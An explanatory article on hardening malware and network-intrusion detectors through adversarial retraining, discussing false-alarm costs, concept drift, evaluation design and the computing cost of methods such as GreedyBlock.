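An adversarial example that fools a detector lies on the benign side of the detector's boundary. To catch it, retraining has to extend the malicious region into space previously classified as benign, and any benign samples in that space become false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags every flow that scores above 0.9, including 10,000 benign flows a day. If another 20,000 benign flows score between 0.8 and 0.9, extending the malicious region down to 0.8 triples the false alarms.

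Retraining also reduces the weight of useful features that an attacker can easily change. In the earlier two-feature example, this made detector B raise a false alarm on a benign sample that detector A had passed.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Bostani and colleagues attribute the fall in F1 after training on PGD and JSMA examples to the many examples that match no real app. These make the two classes seem to overlap where they don't, and the detector loses accuracy on clean data by learning to flag regions that real malware can't reach. For the linear model on 10,000 features, F1 fell further as PGD was allowed more changes. With JSMA on 379 features, a limit of five changes already caused a large drop, and higher limits added little. Bostani and colleagues think this is because JSMA's examples hardly become more misleading as the limit rises.

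Retraining with even a few adversarial examples can worsen performance on clean data. In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) studied neural networks that use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft engine will run before it fails. They generated adversarial examples numbering only 1% of the training data and retrained seven networks for 30 more epochs. This cut the prediction error under attack by 40% on average, but made the error on clean data significantly higher than with standard training.

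Their solution was to keep both the original and retrained versions of each network. A separate model predicts whether a sample has been altered, then sends those that look clean to the original network and suspicious ones to the retrained network. On test data with between 1% and 20% adversarial samples, this combination had a lower error than either version alone for every attack and dataset they tried.

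The arrangement depends on the model that sorts the samples, which did worse when adversarial samples were rare. On one dataset its F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision, was 98% when 20% of the samples were adversarial and 78% when 1% were. Any adversarial sample it misses goes to the original, unhardened network. The study is evidence that retraining can hurt clean performance, but engine data have no benign and malicious classes, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms retraining would cause in a security system.

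### How retraining can raise clean performance

Adversarial examples also give a detector more malware to train on. Each one puts the same malicious code in new surroundings, so a detector trained on many of them may come to rely more on the malicious code itself. Retraining can also act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data too closely. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute the slight rise in their two-class model's clean accuracy after hardening to this effect and to 15 extra rounds of training.

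Bostani and colleagues saw larger gains after training on EvadeDroid's examples. With 10,000 features, F1 rose from 88.9% to 90.4% for the neural network and from 81.4% to 83.6% for the decision tree, while the linear model lost 0.6 points. But retraining largely failed to harden the two detectors that improved. The neural network gained 17.7 points of robust accuracy against EvadeDroid and none against the greedy attack, and the decision tree gained little against either. Training on adversarial examples can therefore improve a detector on clean data without making it much harder to evade.

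Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoMA*, report better clean accuracy and strong robustness. They used versions of MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, for attribution, which here means identifying which of 18 hacker groups a malicious Windows file comes from. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD taking 50 steps.

| Training | Clean files | Files altered with PGD |
|---|---|---|
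| Ordinary | 90.06 | 1.72 |
| FGSM examples | 87.87 | 10.33 |
| Four-step PGD examples | 89.59 | 36.85 |
| RoMA without its two extra loss terms | 83.57 | 51.10 |
| RoMA | 91.00 | 80.13 |

Sun and colleagues tested five other kinds of adversarial training, including the FGSM and PGD versions in the table, and all five gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. RoMA makes its adversarial examples in a single gradient step, but strengthens them with patterns of change that it learns and reuses across files. It also adds two terms to the loss. One encourages similar representations for files from the same group and different representations for files from different groups. The other penalises differences between the network's predictions for a file and for its altered version.

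The gain on clean files seems to come mainly from the first of these terms. Without it, clean accuracy fell to 84.42%, and without either term it fell to 83.57%, well below ordinary training. When the learned patterns were removed instead, clean accuracy fell by only 0.32 points, but robust accuracy fell to 14.16%. Since the first term might also help a network that never trains on adversarial examples, the comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of hardening.

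The 0.94-point gain over ordinary training is also small, roughly 12 files in a test set of about 1,270. Because every file in the collection is malware, the experiment can't measure false alarms, which are often the most harmful part of a drop in ordinary detection performance.

### Why small losses matter

Suppose a network carries 10 million benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones a day. Suppose also that retraining raises recall on ordinary attacks from 90% to 95%, but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

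| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught per day | 900 | 950 |
| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.7% |

When accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, analysts have to check 20,000 more false alarms a day, or 400 for every additional attack caught, even though the change looks negligible in a table of results. Retraining may still be worthwhile if attackers are actively evading the old detector, but the benefit then has to come from the altered attacks that the retrained detector stops.

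A defender who can't check 30,000 alarms a day can raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back at 0.1%, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Li and colleagues compared their detectors at fixed false-alarm rates, so in their results hardening reduced ordinary detection rather than raising false alarms.

A drop in F1 doesn't show whether a detector is missing more malware or raising more false alarms. If a detector catches 80 of the 100 malicious apps in a set of 1,000 and raises 20 false alarms, its F1 is 80%. If it later catches only 72, with the same 20 false alarms, F1 falls to 75%. F1 also falls to about 75% if the detector still catches 80 but raises 34 false alarms, which gives analysts 70% more false alarms than before.

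### Seven Android detectors in the first month and afterwards

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors over fifteen rounds, using either their learned policy or the greedy attack APG. They then tested the detectors on ordinary apps, about 10% of them malicious, with F1 as their main measure of clean performance. The table gives F1 in percent for the first month after the training period and for a longer period that they describe as three years.

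| Detector | First month: not hardened | First month: policy | First month: APG | Three years: not hardened | Three years: policy | Three years: APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| SecSVM (linear, with capped weights) | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
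| RAMDA (neural network) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| HCC (neural network) | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 27.8 |

In the first month, detectors lost an average of 5.6 points after training on the policy's examples and 3.1 after training on APG's. With policy training, the two linear models and DRMD lost between 8.0 and 17.9 points, while the other four detectors lost only 0.7 on average. The linear models' losses fit Bostani and colleagues' finding that linear models adapt poorly to adversarial examples. DRMD's loss is harder to explain, since it also uses a neural network, and deep networks lost little in Bostani and colleagues' experiments.

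APG training lowered the linear DREBIN detector's performance on clean data by only one point, but the detector remained easy to evade, so the small loss does not make the training worthwhile. The random forest had the best result, since policy training lowered its F1 by 1.5 points and made it the hardest of the seven detectors to evade.

#### The later months

The long-term figure is the area under a detector's monthly F1 curve, scaled to be roughly the average monthly score. McFadden and colleagues calculated it for detectors trained on 2021 apps and for detectors trained on 2022 apps, then averaged the two. Their collection ends in 2024, so the detectors trained on 2022 apps could be tested on at most two later years of data.

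All the detectors deteriorated badly because of drift, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines as change over time in the statistical properties of the data behind a trained model. McFadden and colleagues count three kinds of change as drift: changes in the features of apps, in the share of malware, and in what a feature means, as when a permission once typical of malware becomes common in ordinary apps. A detector that starts with an F1 of 80% and averages 27% has lost far more to drift than any of the seven lost to hardening in the first month.

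Hardening offset a little of this. Policy training raised the average over time from 26.7% to 29.5%, and APG training raised it to 27.8%. Under both methods, the same four detectors improved and the other three got worse. Changes in the first month poorly predicted changes over the whole period. SecSVM lost the most in the first month, 17.9 points, but over the whole period it was 7.5 points better than its unhardened version. HCC lost only 0.6 points in the first month but 2.3 points over the whole period.

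McFadden and colleagues think the altered apps help because they expose a detector to more malware variants than the original data do. Drift and evasion also overlap in practice. *Trident* (2026) cites research in which malware developers often submitted early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the results and revised the code until no product flagged it. Later malware may therefore contain some of the same kinds of changes that laboratory attacks make. If so, hardening should help more when attackers cause the drift than when it comes from changes in ordinary software. These results cover only Android apps, and traffic on a company network may drift differently.

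### How clean updates can undo hardening

The usual remedy for drift is active learning, which regularly updates the model with newly labelled samples, as Herzog and colleagues simulated. According to *Trident*, this works but is slow and expensive because experts have to label the samples. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tries to retrain less often by using a second model to monitor incoming malware and retraining only when that model detects drift.

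McFadden and colleagues combined hardening with monthly active learning, using 400 newly labelled apps for each update. They compared five ways of maintaining the detectors. In the last one, each update also included new adversarial examples. They made these by training a new attack policy each month on the malware collected in that period, and labelled the altered apps as malware without further expert labelling. The table gives averages over time, in percent, for all seven detectors.

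| Maintenance | F1 on clean apps | Attack success, full knowledge of the detector | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Monthly clean updates | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardening at the start, then monthly clean updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Monthly updates with clean and adversarial apps | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

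Clean updates nearly doubled F1, while hardening alone raised it by less than three points. Applying clean updates to hardened detectors restored most of the F1 but raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%.

Improved attacks can't explain that rise, because McFadden and colleagues fixed each attack policy at the end of the training period. Hardened detectors that received no updates kept the rate at 0.1% over the same months. The updates must therefore have weakened the other detectors, though most of their protection survived. This weakening probably happened because training on clean apps alone doesn't penalise a detector for returning to features that are useful but easy to alter.

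Adding adversarial examples to every update avoided nearly all of this damage. F1 on clean data was 49.0%, compared with 49.8% for clean updates alone, and attack success stayed below 1% for both kinds of attacker. This 0.8-point drop is much smaller than the 5.6 points by which hardening reduced F1 in the first month, but the two aren't directly comparable because the smaller figure is based on averages over years in which all the detectors performed poorly.

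Keeping the attackers fixed helps isolate the effect of the updates, but it also makes the detectors look safer than they are. The 0.6% figure doesn't cover an attacker who relearns every month, as the defender does, or who finds new pieces of benign code. Both advantages made attacks on hardened detectors more successful in McFadden and colleagues' other experiments.

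## How should the two be combined in practice?

A defender needs to test the detector on adversarial examples before retraining, to find out how weak it is, and again afterwards, to find out how much retraining helped. The comparison is informative only if the training data contains no close relatives of the test samples, and if the two versions of the detector were trained identically except for the added adversarial examples.

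### Splitting the data before altering it

The first step is to split the clean data into training and test sets, before running any attack. Suppose a researcher instead alters every malicious sample in five ways and then splits the pool at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each altered sample in the test set, each of the other four versions has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that none of them is there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every adversarial test sample would have a near-copy in the training data, and the retrained detector could score well just by recognising the original malware.

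Splitting the originals first and altering each part separately prevents this. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) alters malicious flows before partitioning them, but takes its final test set from a separate dataset that belongs to the simulated attacker. That is also safe if the two datasets share no flows.

A random split of the originals still leaves related samples in both the training and test sets. Splitting by time helps, because a deployed detector always runs on data newer than its training data. The defender should also keep some malware families out of training, since members of a family often share code. This gives two clean test sets, one of later samples from known families and one of samples from unseen families.

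Network traffic from the same recording session or attack should be kept together. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) assigns whole capture files to either training or testing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) holds out whole attack events, using the day as an approximation for some of them when a dataset doesn't record which flows belong together.

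Test data can leak into training in less obvious ways too. If a detector reads windows of 20 consecutive flows and a new window starts every 5 flows, neighbouring windows share 15 flows, and the same flows can end up in both the training and test sets. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by using non-overlapping windows. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends removing exact duplicates before the split, and using only training data to fit scalers and select features. Any model that helps make the training examples, such as a substitute detector or a generator, should also be fitted only on training data.

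The defender also needs a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to set thresholds and choose between versions of a detector. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that making these choices with data from the test period gives the detector information it would not have before deployment.

### Measuring the unretrained detector

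Next, the defender uses benign validation samples to set the original detector's threshold at a false-alarm rate that analysts can handle. The defender then runs the detector on the clean and adversarial test sets and must keep the two scores separate, because a pooled score depends on the proportion of adversarial samples. These baseline scores show whether the detector needs hardening, and they are needed to calculate how much retraining improved it.

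It also helps to test the detector on malware with random changes of the same size as the attack's. If these evade the detector as often as the attack does, it is sensitive to any change of that size, not just adversarial ones. In Zaro's tests, random changes barely affected the convolutional network, while the strongest attacks, limited to changes of the same size, got about four in five flows past it.

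### Retraining with two controls

Retraining on adversarial examples changes several things at once. The detector trains for longer, and it sees more malware. To separate these effects, the defender can train two more detectors from the same starting point:

- One gets the same amount of extra training on clean data, with the same number of additional malicious samples, all unaltered.
- The other gets the same number of randomly altered samples, with the same kinds and sizes of change as the attack makes.

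The table shows how the results might look. The figures are invented.

| Detector | Attack success | Ordinary malware caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% |
| Extra clean training | 76% | 93% |
| Random alterations | 65% | 92% |
| Adversarial examples | 20% | 91% |

Attack success fell by 60 points with the adversarial examples. In the controls, random alterations accounted for 15 of those points, so choosing misleading changes contributed the other 45. Ordinary detection also improved slightly, but it improved more with extra clean training, so the adversarial examples made it slightly worse relative to that control.

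The gap between random and chosen changes can be large in practice, as Lucas and colleagues found with MalConv. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report a slight rise in clean accuracy, which is harder to interpret because no control model was trained for the same 15 extra rounds on clean data alone.

Each detector should be trained several times with different random seeds, because random variation can affect the results more than the treatment does. When Zaro left port scans out of the training data, the random forest caught 81% to 85% of them in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three.

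### Four tests after retraining

The next step is to run the same four tests on the retrained detector and the controls. Each test can reveal a problem that the others miss, so the table also shows what a study may have missed if it left one out.

| Test | What it measures | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data at a fixed false-alarm rate | The effect on ordinary detection | The detector catches more adversarial examples because it flags more of everything |
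| Stored examples, made against the original detector | Whether the detector learned to handle the known attack | Old adversarial examples still work, even if new attacks on the retrained detector fail |
| New examples, made against the retrained detector | Resistance to an attacker who adapts | The weakness has moved to other features |
| An attack left out of training | How far the robustness extends | The detector resists only one way of altering samples |

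For the clean test, the defender resets each detector's threshold on the benign validation samples so that all detectors start with the same false-alarm rate. The rate may still drift. Zaro set thresholds for 1% false alarms but measured 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic, so a study should report the measured rate as well as the target.

A detector can score well on average across all thresholds and still fail at the threshold in use. Zaro's XGBoost detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.949 on port scans left out of its training, but it caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

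The new examples have to come from an attack that starts again from scratch. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that if an attack policy was used in hardening, any further examples it produces come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a good score on them is not a representative measure of robustness. Testing only on stored examples would have missed the collapse that Hu and Tan, and also Hoang and colleagues, saw once the attacker retrained.

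On the fourth test, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warned early that an evasion technique may no longer be a valid measure of the benefit once a defender has trained on it. The attack left out of training should make different changes, since another search through the same changes is a much easier test. It doesn't need more knowledge of the detector. Bostani and colleagues found that, in most cases, networks hardened with PGD on the larger feature set did worse against EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's output, than against a greedy attack with full knowledge of the detector. They therefore recommend testing with both kinds of attacker.

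Evaluations should score malware from unseen families separately from unfamiliar attacks on known malware, because the two test different abilities. Zaro's unhardened transformer network caught at least 94.6% of altered flows from known attack families at budgets up to 0.2, but only 22.8% of flows from families left out of its training.

When a published table omits a test, the reader should treat the result as unknown. For example, Alatawi's low attack success rates after retraining come from stored examples of familiar attacks, so they don't establish how the detector would perform on the other two adversarial tests. If a table omits the original detector, its final scores may still be useful for choosing a product, but they can't show that retraining helped.

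### Choosing the share, source and labels

The share of adversarial examples controls how strongly they pull on the detector's parameters. Lucas and colleagues write the balance for neural networks as:

total loss = *λ* × loss on adversarial examples + (1 − *λ*) × loss on clean samples

Setting *λ* to 0.5 is common and gives both kinds equal weight, but it isn't right for every model. Bostani and colleagues advise starting with a small share and raising it gradually while watching clean and robust performance. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had to adjust the ratio for the model that names malware families after it lost clean accuracy in some rounds, partly through forgetting what it had learned earlier. The defender should tune the ratio on the validation set, because tuning it on the test set would make the test scores too optimistic.

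The best source of adversarial examples for retraining is an attack that makes the changes a real attacker could make, in enough variety. Less realistic attacks that are easier to run sometimes work too, so it is worth running a small pilot that retrains the model on a few hundred of their examples and tests it against a realistic attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, more of them won't help. Bostani and colleagues dispute this as a general rule, because their neural networks often became more robust as the share of such examples grew. A failed pilot is a good reason to try another attack before generating more examples from the same one, but it doesn't prove that more would be useless.

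Adversarial examples are also a poor substitute for new malware. *Phantomware* (2026) tested tools that extend a Windows file's header, shift its sections, append bytes or search for changes with a genetic algorithm. These tools did not consistently produce samples diverse and representative enough for data augmentation.

Altered malware normally keeps the label "malicious". That label is only correct if the malware still works, so the defender should run a sample of the altered programs on an isolated machine. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag files that do no harm. The defender can instead use a separate "adversarial" class, but then only samples that the detector classifies as benign should count as successful attacks. Later updates should also include adversarial examples, because updating on clean data alone can undo some of the hardening.

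### What the examples cost

Dyrmishi and colleagues' timings show how much the choice of attack affects the budget for Windows malware. The third column is derived from these timings, and the last column gives the gains the researchers measured after retraining on 1,500 examples.

| Attack | Time per example | 10,000 examples | Gain in robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.002 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.6 points |
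| MoEvA2, with rules | 36 seconds | 100 hours | −0.5 points |
| AIMED | 45.3 seconds | 126 hours | 19.0 points |

MoEvA2 takes almost as long as AIMED and gave no protection, so a long running time doesn't guarantee useful examples. These times also exclude engineering work. A defender can take PGD from a standard library, but MoEvA2 needs an expert to write down the constraints on the features, and attacks that edit malware need a secure environment.

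For a single round of retraining, many machines can generate adversarial examples in parallel, because no example depends on another. With 100 machines, 126 hours of work takes about 75 minutes. Min-max training is harder to speed up because it needs new examples as the detector changes.

Testing can take longer than training. At AIMED's speed, generating the 1,500 training examples takes about 19 hours. Attacking the original detector, the retrained one and the two controls with 1,000 new examples each takes about 50 hours, or 250 hours with five random seeds. A defender short of time could run the slow attack once on every detector, and repeat it with other seeds only for the retrained detector and the control with random alterations.

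### Cheaper hardening for detectors that read raw bytes

Adversarial training requires especially heavy computation for detectors like MalConv. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, estimate that the earlier min-max training on all three attacks (Disp, IPR and Kreuk) took about 173 days on one processor. Their alternative, GreedyBlock, overwrites influential bytes with misleading ones and skips the step that takes the most computation, which is making sure each altered program still runs.

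Their earlier version of this idea, Greedy, protected poorly and hurt ordinary detection. GreedyBlock makes four changes:

1. It groups the misleading bytes into one to five continuous blocks, as Disp and Kreuk do, so that the network learns not to trust any single stretch of the file.
2. It uses dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's inputs and internal values to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on a few bytes.
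3. It alters one file per batch instead of half the batch, which protects ordinary detection and saves time.
4. It also tries smaller changes and up to three passes through the data instead of one.

The table compares the most robust network from each kind of training. For Disp and Kreuk, the attacker could change or add up to 5% of a file.

| Training | IPR success | Disp success | Kreuk success | Ordinary malware caught at 0.1% false alarms | Computing time |
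|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Min-max on all three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2.3 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 10.8 days |

GreedyBlock did better than min-max training on every measure and took about 6% as long. Its training examples did not come from any of the three attacks, so the result is also some evidence of transfer, although the blocks deliberately imitate two of the attacks.

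The comparison somewhat favors GreedyBlock. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 networks with different settings and chose the one that was most robust on the same 100 malicious files used in the table. Some of GreedyBlock's lead may therefore be luck, and measuring how much would require an attack on new files. The 10.8 days also cover only one network, whereas attacking all 375 took several months.

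They developed robustness proxies to shorten the search. These are quick measurements that predict how well a network will resist the slow attacks. Some measure how sharply the network's output responds to changes in individual bytes. Others are its threshold, its ordinary detection rate and its resistance to the Kreuk attack. Kreuk takes about 5 seconds per file, compared with 487 for Disp and 908 for IPR. A linear regression, fitted to networks that had already faced the full attacks, combines the proxies into one prediction.

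In one trial, networks that caught less than 80% of ordinary malware were discarded first, which left 246. Attacks on 49 of these were used to fit the regression, and only the tenth of the rest that it predicted to be most robust were then attacked. This meant attacking 69 networks instead of 375, and it almost always found one as robust as the best in the whole pool. In another trial, the less promising networks also had their training stopped early, which cut training by about 40% and left only 50 networks to attack.

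Proxies work better for eliminating weak networks than for choosing the best one. Among the 12 networks left at the end of the second trial, predicted and measured robustness had almost no correlation (0.06). Those networks still have to be tested against the real attacks, and a proxy fitted to these three attacks may not predict resistance to a fourth.

### When testing alone is enough

A buyer comparing finished products doesn't need to retrain anything. The buyer should test each product with the same malware, permitted changes and number of queries, at the same measured false-alarm rate. Each product should be attacked separately, because stored examples favour whichever product least resembles the model they were made against. Zaro's study is a comparison of this kind, although its detectors were research models.

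When a defender cannot retrain a model, perhaps because the supplier keeps its parameters and training data secret, they can only test it. The results can still guide other measures, such as filtering the input, adding a second detector or replacing the product.

Those measures need the same clean and adversarial tests. Lucas and colleagues (2023) describe two filters for networks that read raw bytes. Blanking out the parts of a file that don't contain executable code greatly weakened the Kreuk attack and did little harm to ordinary detection, though an attacker might disguise which parts are executable. Randomly masking a quarter of the executable bytes lowered the Disp attack's success from 86% to 65%, but detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 56%. A defender who ran only the adversarial test would not have seen that drop and might have adopted the second filter.

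### When retraining is not the remedy

Retraining can't separate samples that have identical features. A defender can check for these by searching for identical feature lists with different labels, in the clean data and again after the attack. Zaro found only 28 such flows among about 2.1 million, 14 benign and 14 port scans, so this limit hardly affected the clean data in that study.

An exact match is the extreme case. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite research on packed (compressed or encrypted) Windows programs, in which models that used only features of the stored file had learned to detect packing and could not reliably tell packed malware from packed benign software. The defender then needs different information, for example from unpacking the program or running it in isolation and recording what it does. Once the new features separate the classes, the defender can train a new detector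 and restart the procedure with a new baseline.
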